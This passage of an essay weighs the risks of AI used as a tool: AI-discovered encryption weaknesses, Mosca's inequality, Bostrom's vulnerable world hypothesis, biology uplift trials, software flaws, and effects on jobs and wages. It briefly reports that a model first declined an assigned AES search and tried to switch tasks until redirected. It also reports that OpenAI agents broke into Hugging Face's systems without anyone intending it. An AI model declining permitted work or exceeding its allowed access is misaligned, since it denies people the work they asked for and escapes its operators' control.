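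Mallory Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues more generally that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break the encryption people use. Her example is the question of whether P = NP, or whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Even if someone proved that it is, the consequences for encryption would depend on how efficient the new methods for solving such problems were. Cryptographers also expect their encryption methods to fail eventually, and they design systems so that engineers can swap one method for another.

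Her argument is convincing about the lattice papers, where anyone can read the proofs and work out the computation required. It is less convincing about the undisclosed weaknesses, which outsiders cannot check. But the people who have seen them are also fairly calm. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but said there was no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, thought that a family of elliptic curves including P-256 had probably become somewhat weaker, but he did not take the browser makers' haste as a sign that they believed anyone could break P-256 in practice.

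### Mosca's inequality

Even without an immediate threat to encryption, information that has to stay secret for a long time could be at risk. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and read it once someone finds a way to break the encryption, and later upgrades can't protect the recorded copy. Security specialists call this tactic "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA says adversaries are already using it.

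The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the problem to a short inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to migrate to a safe method, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old one. Some data is exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

The last message sent before the migration ends goes out under the old method in year *y* and has to stay secret until year *x* + *y*. If the break comes sooner than that, anyone who kept a copy can read the message while it still matters. Suppose medical records must stay private for 10 years, a hospital needs 5 years to migrate, and the break is 12 years away. The last vulnerable record must stay private until year 15, so it is exposed for three years. A record sent today would be safe because its 10 years run out before the break, but records sent after year 2, while the hospital is still migrating,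 would be at risk.

| Situation | *x* | *y* | *z* | Years in which some secrets are readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital above | 10 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| A discovery brings the break forward to year 6 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| The same discovery, but the hospital migrates in one year | 10 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Data that matters for only one year, with the original dates | 1 | 5 | 12 | none |

An AI that finds a shortcut reduces *z*, possibly overnight. Defenders mostly have to respond by reducing *y*, and past a certain point that isn't enough. In the second row, the records the hospital has already sent must stay private for ten years, but the break is six years away, so they would be exposed for four years even if the hospital migrated instantly.

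Real migration timetables leave little spare time. Google aims to finish its own migration by 2029, which Aaronson calls wise in Semafor's *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns*, because effective quantum computers could plausibly exist by then. Britain's cyber security agency gives large organisations until 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The 2029 date is a precaution, not a forecast, but if the break did come then, an organisation that took until 2035 would spend six years sending messages that attackers could read, including those that needed to stay secret only briefly. Organisations also differ greatly in *y*. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to need months, while American rules allow some older national security systems until 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources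 for National Security Systems*.

The inequality treats the break as a single date, but a new attack is usually expensive at first, so *z* may be close to zero for a diplomat whom a rich state is watching and decades for someone's holiday photos. The inequality also assumes that somebody has recorded the data and that only the old method protected it. Mozilla reports that 52% of the secure connections Firefox starts already use post-quantum encryption, and most of the rest can't use it until website operators upgrade their servers.

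Signatures are different, because a forger can't use a newly broken key to deceive a browser in the past. An ordinary website only needs to replace its keys before the signature scheme is broken. But some devices have the key that checks their updates built into the hardware. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* includes the NSA's warning that such parts may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A machine bought today with a vulnerable key could therefore accept forged updates from the time the scheme is broken until the machine is retired.

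### How tool-like were these systems?

Mythos was working as an agent when it found the July results. For HAWK, several copies of the model worked together in a sealed-off computing environment, where they could read published research, run calculations and message one another. The human operator mostly advised on project management. For AES, a researcher set up a system that let the model propose and test ideas, then sent it only three substantive prompts over three days.

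The goal still came from the researcher, as it would with a tool. In its first runs on AES, the model declined to look seriously for an improvement, responding that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. When it later tried to switch to another cipher, the researcher told it to stay on AES and look for something worth publishing.

If Mythos had been a strict tool, able only to reply with text, people would have had to run every experiment and type the results back in. The search would have been much slower, and more mistakes would probably have gone unnoticed. Mythos took about a week to find the AES attack, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to confirm, because anyone could run the code on a small version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the key.

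So restricting the system to answering questions would probably have delayed the discoveries, which helps defenders who are trying to finish migrating before *z*. The restriction would not have changed what happened afterwards. HAWK's designers would still have withdrawn the scheme after reading the paper. The model did not contact the designers or touch anyone's encrypted data.

An answer can't do damage alone in the sense that an attacker would also have to act on it, for example by tapping a cable, paying for computers and keeping quiet. But defenders can't see who else has found the answer, so once they believe it exists, they have to pay for new certificates and hardware even if no attacker ever appears.

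### Should the research slow down?

The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to restrict further work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. The companies appear to be continuing, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Their joint statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If a weakness exists, it is better for people who will warn the public to find it first.

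The events of 2026 give this view some support. The two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third laboratory with a similar model could do the same. The weaknesses had always existed, and people were protected only as long as nobody knew about them.

The argument is weaker if the American companies are well ahead. If nobody else could make these discoveries for three years, a pause might let much of the internet migrate first. Research results can also be stolen. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) reports that the *Financial Times* found the two companies' security would withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states. A stolen result could let adversaries who have been storing encrypted traffic decrypt it sooner. Even a careful warning reveals something, as when cryptographers searched the NSA's advisory for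 clues and settled on P-256.

The companies have tried to reduce these risks without stopping. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and kept their methods secret. But this secrecy makes it harder for engineers who must replace a weakened method to know which alternatives to trust. For this reason, the review group had asked AI companies to share which systems they attacked, what they tried, and which systems withstood the attacks.

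## What happens when anyone can ask for expert help in causing harm?

A few well-funded laboratories found the weaknesses in encryption, and they chose to warn people. A general AI tool would also give expert help to many millions of ordinary users, and nobody can count on all of them to act as responsibly. Very few will want to kill strangers or shut down a hospital's computers, but the main worry about misuse is that among so many users there could still be someone who does.

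### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than wise policy. He also points out that a technology can't be un-invented.

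Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and some glass had been enough. Other physicists would have had the same idea even if Szilard had kept quiet, and pieces of glass would have lain around for years after a government ban. In the more optimistic version of the story, people destroy many cities, and the survivors live under constant surveillance, with execution on the spot for anyone who keeps forbidden materials. In the worse version, law and order breaks down completely. Even the optimistic version has no privacy or fair trials, so trying to contain such a discovery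 could wreck a society's institutions too.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has first left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the world's present condition, in which police can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, and countries can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

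He describes four ways in which a world could be vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the rival unable to retaliate |
| 2b | A great many people have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up to devastation | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
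| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and people set it off by accident | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

A tool AI could contribute to any of these, but Type 1 depends most directly on how many people can use it, and also on how much harm one success would do. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year. That would be terrible, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a disease that killed billions, a single success would be enough, and he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

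Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that nobody should be confident it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world towards easy nukes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance as the remedy. Nielsen calls such easy methods of mass destruction "recipes for ruin". He says nobody knows of one today, and whether something counts as one would depend partly on its surroundings. For example, a germ that would devastate one population might not harm another that was already immune.

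The urn is a good way to think about what a black ball would do, but it doesn't show whether one exists. A general AI would matter either way, because it would let people draw balls faster and would explain each one to anyone who asked.

### The chance that at least one user succeeds

Suppose that *N* people use a tool, and each has the same small probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. The chance that one particular user doesn't cause one is 1 − *p*. If the users are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

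1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

The table uses a *p* of one in ten million. That figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one.

| Users | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 million | about 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 63% | 1 |
| 100 million | over 99.99% | 10 |

Years count in the same way as users, so a million people using the tool for ten years also gives 63%. A developer who looks only at typical users will miss this risk, because each of them is almost perfectly safe.

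The formula assumes that users succeed or fail independently, but real users ask the same tool and may receive the same answer. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the tool's recipe has a flaw and never works, and a 10% chance that it works and gives each user a one-in-a-million chance of success. The average *p* is still one in ten million, but with ten million users the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 63% to about 10%. The expected number of catastrophes is still one, so if the recipe does work, there will probably be about ten. Imitation can also produce clusters, since, as Bostrom notes, the possibility would be on everyone's mind after one such attack.

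Real users don't all have the same *p* either. If only 100 of a million users would ever attempt mass murder, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the formula again gives about 10%. Adding nine million harmless users would no longer raise it to 63%. The risk depends on how many people would try and how likely each is to succeed. Both can change as models improve, companies add safeguards, and police learn what to look for.

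To cause harm deliberately, a person has to want to do it, obtain the materials and do the work competently. Advice from an AI helps mainly with the work, and researchers have tried to measure how much it helps.

### What the biology trials found

Researchers call this improvement "uplift". They usually give one group AI and the internet and a second group only the internet, then compare how many people in each complete a task. Participants do related laboratory work or answer written questions rather than build a weapon.

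The largest laboratory trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and asked them to work alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Seventy-seven had the leading AI models with safety filters switched off, and 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

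This null result is weaker than it looks, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their later analysis, which pooled all the tasks, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish. So the trial is good evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but not against a moderate one.

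The result still surprised experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), who had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result.

Studies done entirely on computers have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each worked under one condition. Across eight sets of tasks, people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the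 four sets where a comparison was possible. That comparison may overstate their advantage, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

Similarly, the UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from such studies that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

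To see roughly how much this could matter, suppose AI multiplied the chance of success of each of the million users above, who together pose a 10% risk, by one of these figures. A factor of 1.4 would raise the risk to about 13%, and a factor of 4.16 would raise it to about 34%. These are not forecasts, because the trials measured harmless tasks and their participants had no wish to hurt anyone. But in this example, the risk depends heavily on whether AI comes to help people as much in the laboratory as it does on screen.

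The size of the uplift also depends on the comparison group. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection cautions that it was not statistically significant. This design suits a company that wants to know what its own release would add. But each model in a long series could add only a little to the one before, and pass every such test, while the total help available to a novice grew a great deal.

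### Is hands-on skill a lasting barrier?

The usual explanation for the gap between screen and laboratory is tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. For example, a cook can follow a recipe exactly and still ruin the sauce. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone perform a technique makes it easier to copy.

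If that explanation is right, a tool that only gives advice should do little to lower the barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks and found another explanation. One of the core tasks required people to plan which materials to combine before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that poor manual skill was the problem. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could work, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

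Much of the failure therefore came before the hands-on work began, and the AI's advice was often wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had planned correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who identified the right plan may also have been more careful in the lab. It also covers only one of three core tasks. A new trial with current models would be more informative than another reanalysis, and Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

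Some kinds of tacit knowledge are also much easier to acquire than others. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, while expert judgement takes years. It argues that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only the basic skills. The trial partly supports the paper, since more than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive, far more than the researchers had expected. But after eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, more than nine in ten participants still could not finish the core tasks. This suggests that the estimate of weeks may be right for individual skills but too short for a whole project.

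AI is still fairly weak at expert-level work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked what to do next. The best, GPT-6 Astra, met 41% of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge but did not apply it. Giving such a hint usually takes training in biology.

This suggests that the most dangerous user may be someone with partial training who is stuck on one step, and trials of novices provide little evidence about such people. METR wants researchers to start designing trials for teams of experts, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. METR also suspects that trials may underestimate what real users can do, because real users have longer to learn what a model can do. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the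 AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells.

### Materials and motives

Even a perfect adviser can't supply the ingredients for an attack. Hong and colleagues gave their trial participants a stocked laboratory, whereas a real attacker would have to buy supplies and set one up. Each purchase gives a supplier a chance to notice something odd. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own the machine that makes it.

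This protection is very strong for nuclear bombs but weaker for biological weapons, because biological equipment has many ordinary uses and keeps getting cheaper. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that people can buy some of the necessary toolkits online for a few hundred dollars. It also quotes the microbiologist Michael Imperiale, who stresses that unleashing a deadly agent is much harder than getting hold of its genetic material.

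Another reason for calm is that hardly anyone wants to commit mass murder. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a group that studies long-term risks, says the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it. Most people are busy with other things, and those who do want to kill rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack.

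Few people have both the desire and the skill to cause mass death, and an AI that supplies expertise would weaken that protection. Suppose one person in a million has the desire and one in 10,000 has the skill. If the two are unrelated, we would expect fewer than one person in a world of eight billion to have both. If AI raised the share of people with enough skill to one in 100, we would expect about 80. These figures are invented, and the real effect could be larger. A scientific career puts someone among colleagues for years, which probably discourages or exposes many dangerous people, and someone who gets advice from a chatbot can skip those years.

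History gives some support to both sides. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried in the 1980s and 1990s to obtain weapons that could kill nearly everyone, so people with both the wish and substantial resources exist. But the cult came nowhere near its aim. Nobody knows how much of the failure came from poor scientific advice, which AI could fix, and how much from the ordinary difficulties of running a secret project.

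### Software flaws

The need for hands-on skill and materials hinders cyberattacks much less than biological ones. A cyberattack consists of text, so a strict tool could write all of it and the user would only have to run it. Cyberattacks are therefore likely to succeed more often than biological ones, but most do far less harm than an epidemic. This makes the expected number of successful attacks, *N* × *p*, a more useful measure than the chance of at least one. If ten million people have a tool and one in 10,000 uses it for a successful attack, a country's hospitals, banks and insurers have to cope with 1,000 attacks.

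Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. It also finds that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

The share of flaws that were exploited held steady at 1.4% while the total doubled, so the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to roughly 1,400 in 2026. If attackers had been able to handle only a fixed number, the share would have halved. Most flaws still never lead to an attack, and the number exploited is a poor measure of damage because one flaw in a widely used program can matter more than hundreds in obscure ones.

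Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws, and a flaw stops being useful to attackers once everyone has installed the fix. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026), but few organisations have Microsoft's staff. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

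Only about 4% of those reported flaws had a recorded fix. Some of the reports were probably recent, and some flaws may matter little, but the figure shows that the bottleneck is fixing flaws rather than finding them. A model can search code continuously, while a maintainer has to confirm each report, change the program without breaking it, and persuade users to update. Meanwhile, an attacker with a similar model needs to find only one of the unfixed flaws.

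In August 2026 more than 100 technology and financial organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter urging companies and governments to treat cyber defence as an immediate priority. They claimed there is a "defenders' window" in which AI can help fix weaknesses that have built up for years, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*. The letter followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without anyone intending it. Those models were acting as agents, so the incident isn't evidence about AI used only as a tool. But the window is just as relevant to tools, because defenders still need to act on the AI's answers before attackers do.

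Defenders against biological threats are using AI as well. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A software company can send out a fix within hours of writing it, but even a vaccine that an AI designs in an afternoon has to be tested in trials and manufactured before anyone can receive it.

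## What would such tools do to jobs, wages and growth?

A tool can also do great damage when nobody using it means harm. Suppose a translation agency employs five people, and a new tool drafts translations so well that one person can check as many pages as all five used to translate. A human still approves every page, but the agency now needs only one person to do the same amount of work. The other four keep their jobs only if customers order a lot more translation.

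Suppose also that competition forces the agency to cut its price to a fifth, in step with its costs. How much more customers buy depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If *e* stays constant, customers buy 5<sup>*e*</sup> times as much. Each page takes a fifth of the labour it used to, so employment is multiplied by 5<sup>*e*</sup> ÷ 5, or 5<sup>*e*−1</sup>.

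| Elasticity *e* | Sales multiply by | Employment multiplies by | Jobs left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 45 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 | 2.2 | about 220 |

Keeping a human in the loop does not change these figures. The same tool cuts employment by more than half in one market and more than doubles it in another.

Prices often fall by less than the example assumes. If wages are half of the agency's costs and the other half stays the same, the price falls to 60% of its old level, not 20%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 2.15 times as much, and employment falls to 43% of what it was. An agency with no competitors might not cut its price at all.

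*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one attendant. Cheaper checkout doesn't lead shoppers to buy more groceries, so jobs disappear. In the early nineteenth century, hand-weavers' wages and employment also fell sharply after mechanised looms spread. But Tawil notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. The formula covers only one market, and customers who save money on translation will spend it in other markets, which creates work there.

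People who lose their jobs usually need time to move into that new work. A general AI could make that move harder than earlier machines did, because a translator retraining as a bookkeeper may find bookkeeping firms cutting staff too. Goldman Sachs analysts suggest that AI could displace 6–7% of US jobs while firms adopt it, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026). An economy could probably absorb that loss over ten years, at well under 1% of jobs a year, but perhaps not over two years, at 3% or more a year.

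### A model of AI that only advises

Economists have directly compared AI that only advises with AI that also does the work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) sets out a model in which people differ in knowledge, measured as the share of problems they can solve. Someone with knowledge 0.5 who works alone solves half the problems they meet and produces half a unit of output on average. People can also form firms in which workers take on the problems and pass the hard ones to an expert, whose time is limited.

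In one example, four workers have knowledge 0.5, an expert can solve everything, and each request for help uses up half of one person's working time. The workers get stuck on half of their problems, so their requests fill the expert's time exactly. Separately, the five would produce 3 units (half a unit from each worker and one from the expert). As a firm they produce 4, because the expert solves every problem that a worker can't.

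We now add an AI with knowledge 0.85 and enough computing power to run more copies than people can use. Ide and Talamàs call it non-autonomous if it can only advise, and autonomous if it can also work on problems by itself. Applying their equations to this invented group gives the following incomes.

| | No AI | AI that only advises | AI that also does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four workers | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
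| The expert | 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All five people | 4 | 4.4 | 4.55 |

When the AI can only advise, spare copies sit idle, so competition pushes the price of its advice to zero. Each worker can solve 85% of problems and keeps all the proceeds, while the expert loses four clients and works alone. When the AI can also do the work, each copy could earn 0.85 by itself, so anyone who wants its advice has to pay that much. Four workers sharing one AI adviser pay about 0.21 each and keep 0.64. The expert does much better by supervising about 13 AI workers and solving the problems they can't.

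The general results are similar. The least knowledgeable people do best with AI that only advises, and the most knowledgeable earn more when it can also do the work. Some people in between are worse off with either kind of AI. A weak autonomous AI can leave the least knowledgeable worse off than before, because it competes with them for routine work while the best experts switch to supervising machines. Total output is always higher with autonomous AI, since no computing power sits idle, but much of the extra income goes to whoever owns the computers. Ide and Talamàs therefore see any rule that limits AI's autonomy as a trade-off between output and equality.

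This seemingly strong fairness argument for tool AI depends on some generous assumptions. The model has no unemployment, because Ide and Talamàs assume there is always more work than people and machines can do. They also assume that advice from the AI becomes free, but a company with the only good AI model could charge for it.

The adviser in the model is also much narrower than a tool AI. A person still spends all their time on one piece of work, and the adviser helps only when they get stuck. A real tool can write a whole contract on request for a lawyer to read, so one lawyer can do the work of several. OpenAI has tested its AI systems on professional tasks of this kind, which took people seven hours on average. Tawil reports that expert judges rated the results from GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026, as good as or better than a professional's 83% of the time. So a tool AI can have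 many of the effects that autonomous AI has in the model.

The studies that Ide and Talamàs cite also found mixed effects. When a large company gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant, less skilled workers became much more productive, while the productivity of experienced workers hardly changed. But after ChatGPT appeared, employers advertised fewer office jobs that require little knowledge and more jobs for executives, as the model predicts for a basic AI co-worker.

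### Wages when machines can do everything

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which machines gradually take over every task. Automation pushes wages down because people crowd into the remaining tasks, while investment pushes wages up because more and better equipment makes people more productive at those tasks. Wages rise or fall depending on which is faster.

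| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Tasks at the traditional pace | Grow with the economy, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, then few | Collapse, then recover as investment catches up |

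The fourth scenario is the most relevant to a tool, which might quickly take over most of the thinking in office work and then stall at tasks that need physical work or a person's signature. In that scenario, wages eventually recover without any change in policy, but a household with a mortgage may not be able to wait that long. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) adds that wages can fall if automation is too quick, even if machines never take over all tasks.

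*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) looks further ahead, to a world where computers can do all valuable work. Nobody would then pay a person more than it costs to run a computer that does the same job, so wages settle at that cost. They need not be low, but workers' share of national income shrinks towards zero as the number of computers grows. Suppose people's work stays worth 1 unit while the computers' output grows from 1 unit to 9 and then 99. Workers' share falls from 50% to 10% and then to 1%, even though nobody's pay has been cut. Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo also thinks people may keep doing many of today's jobs indefinitely, because those jobs would matter too little to growth for anyone to use computing power on them.

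Such low shares would matter even if wages held up, because many countries pay for pensions and unemployment insurance with taxes on wages. (Governments that depend less on workers may also listen to them less.)

Restrepo's result doesn't strictly apply to a world that keeps to tool AI, where a person has to decide on each plan and carry it out. If people enforced that rule, it would reserve some essential work for humans.

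### The slowest tasks

Reserving some tasks for people reduces growth. Suppose an architect spends five hours drawing a house and five hours talking to the client and the builders. Even a tool that drew the house instantly would only double the architect's output, because the five hours of talking would remain. Economists call the remaining tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that the idea is usually called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals that failed and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

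Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask how much richer the United States would be if AI did some of its work infinitely well and everything else stayed the same. If that work now makes up a share *s* of the economy, output multiplies by

(1 / (1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>.

Here σ measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is zero, the extra work can't help at all, and as σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit.

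| σ | Gain from unlimited software (*s* = 2%) | Gain from unlimited cognitive labour (*s* = one third) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, which makes unlimited cognitive labour worth a little under a fifth of GDP. That gain would be large by ordinary standards but far smaller than most people would expect. The estimate depends heavily on σ, which nobody has been able to measure in an economy where cognitive labour was nearly free.

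They also simulate growth over time, letting automation speed up research as well as production. If machines improve at the rate they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the second case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

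A permanent tool-only rule would create the last condition. In the model, growth under that condition eventually slows to the rate at which people improve, and nearly all income goes to labour, the opposite of Restrepo's result. But in the slower simulation, keeping some tasks for people makes no visible difference for about 75 years, so a tool-only rule would do little for the workers of the 2030s.

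The historical estimates behind these forecasts are shaky, as Jones and Tonetti partly admit. They asked ChatGPT which tasks American industries had automated each year, and call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to how seriously each group takes weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 and thinks so because automation will come sooner than Jones expects. The weak-links argument looks more persuasive for a strict tool than for agents with robots, since a tool leaves all the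 physical work to people.

AI could cause serious disruption even if growth were slow. Moving every translator into other work might add almost nothing to GDP and still be very hard on translators. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner. Every link has to improve before an economy speeds up, but an attacker can do enormous damage by breaking just one, such as the financial system.

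### Employment since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP, and ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations where models could do the most work, and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the first group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% a year earlier.

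Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and base pay hardly changed. One possible reason for the difference between age groups is that graduates bring mainly what they learned from books, which a language model has also learned, while experienced staff know things nobody has written down.

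The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more to support their own work. The main version of this comparison is based on a classification of conversations with Anthropic's Claude from early 2025, when a person usually typed a request and read the reply. So if AI caused the losses, much of the damage came from AI that people were using as a tool.

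That condition is far from certain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

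Other countries show similar patterns. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that firms that use AI heavily don't have clearly fewer staff than others. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* (2026) reports that South Korea lost 285,000 jobs among people under 30 between mid-2022 and mid-2026, 94% of them in industries highly exposed to AI. Workers in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs in the same industries. South Korea's young population is also shrinking, which explains part of the fall but not why it was concentrated in those industries.

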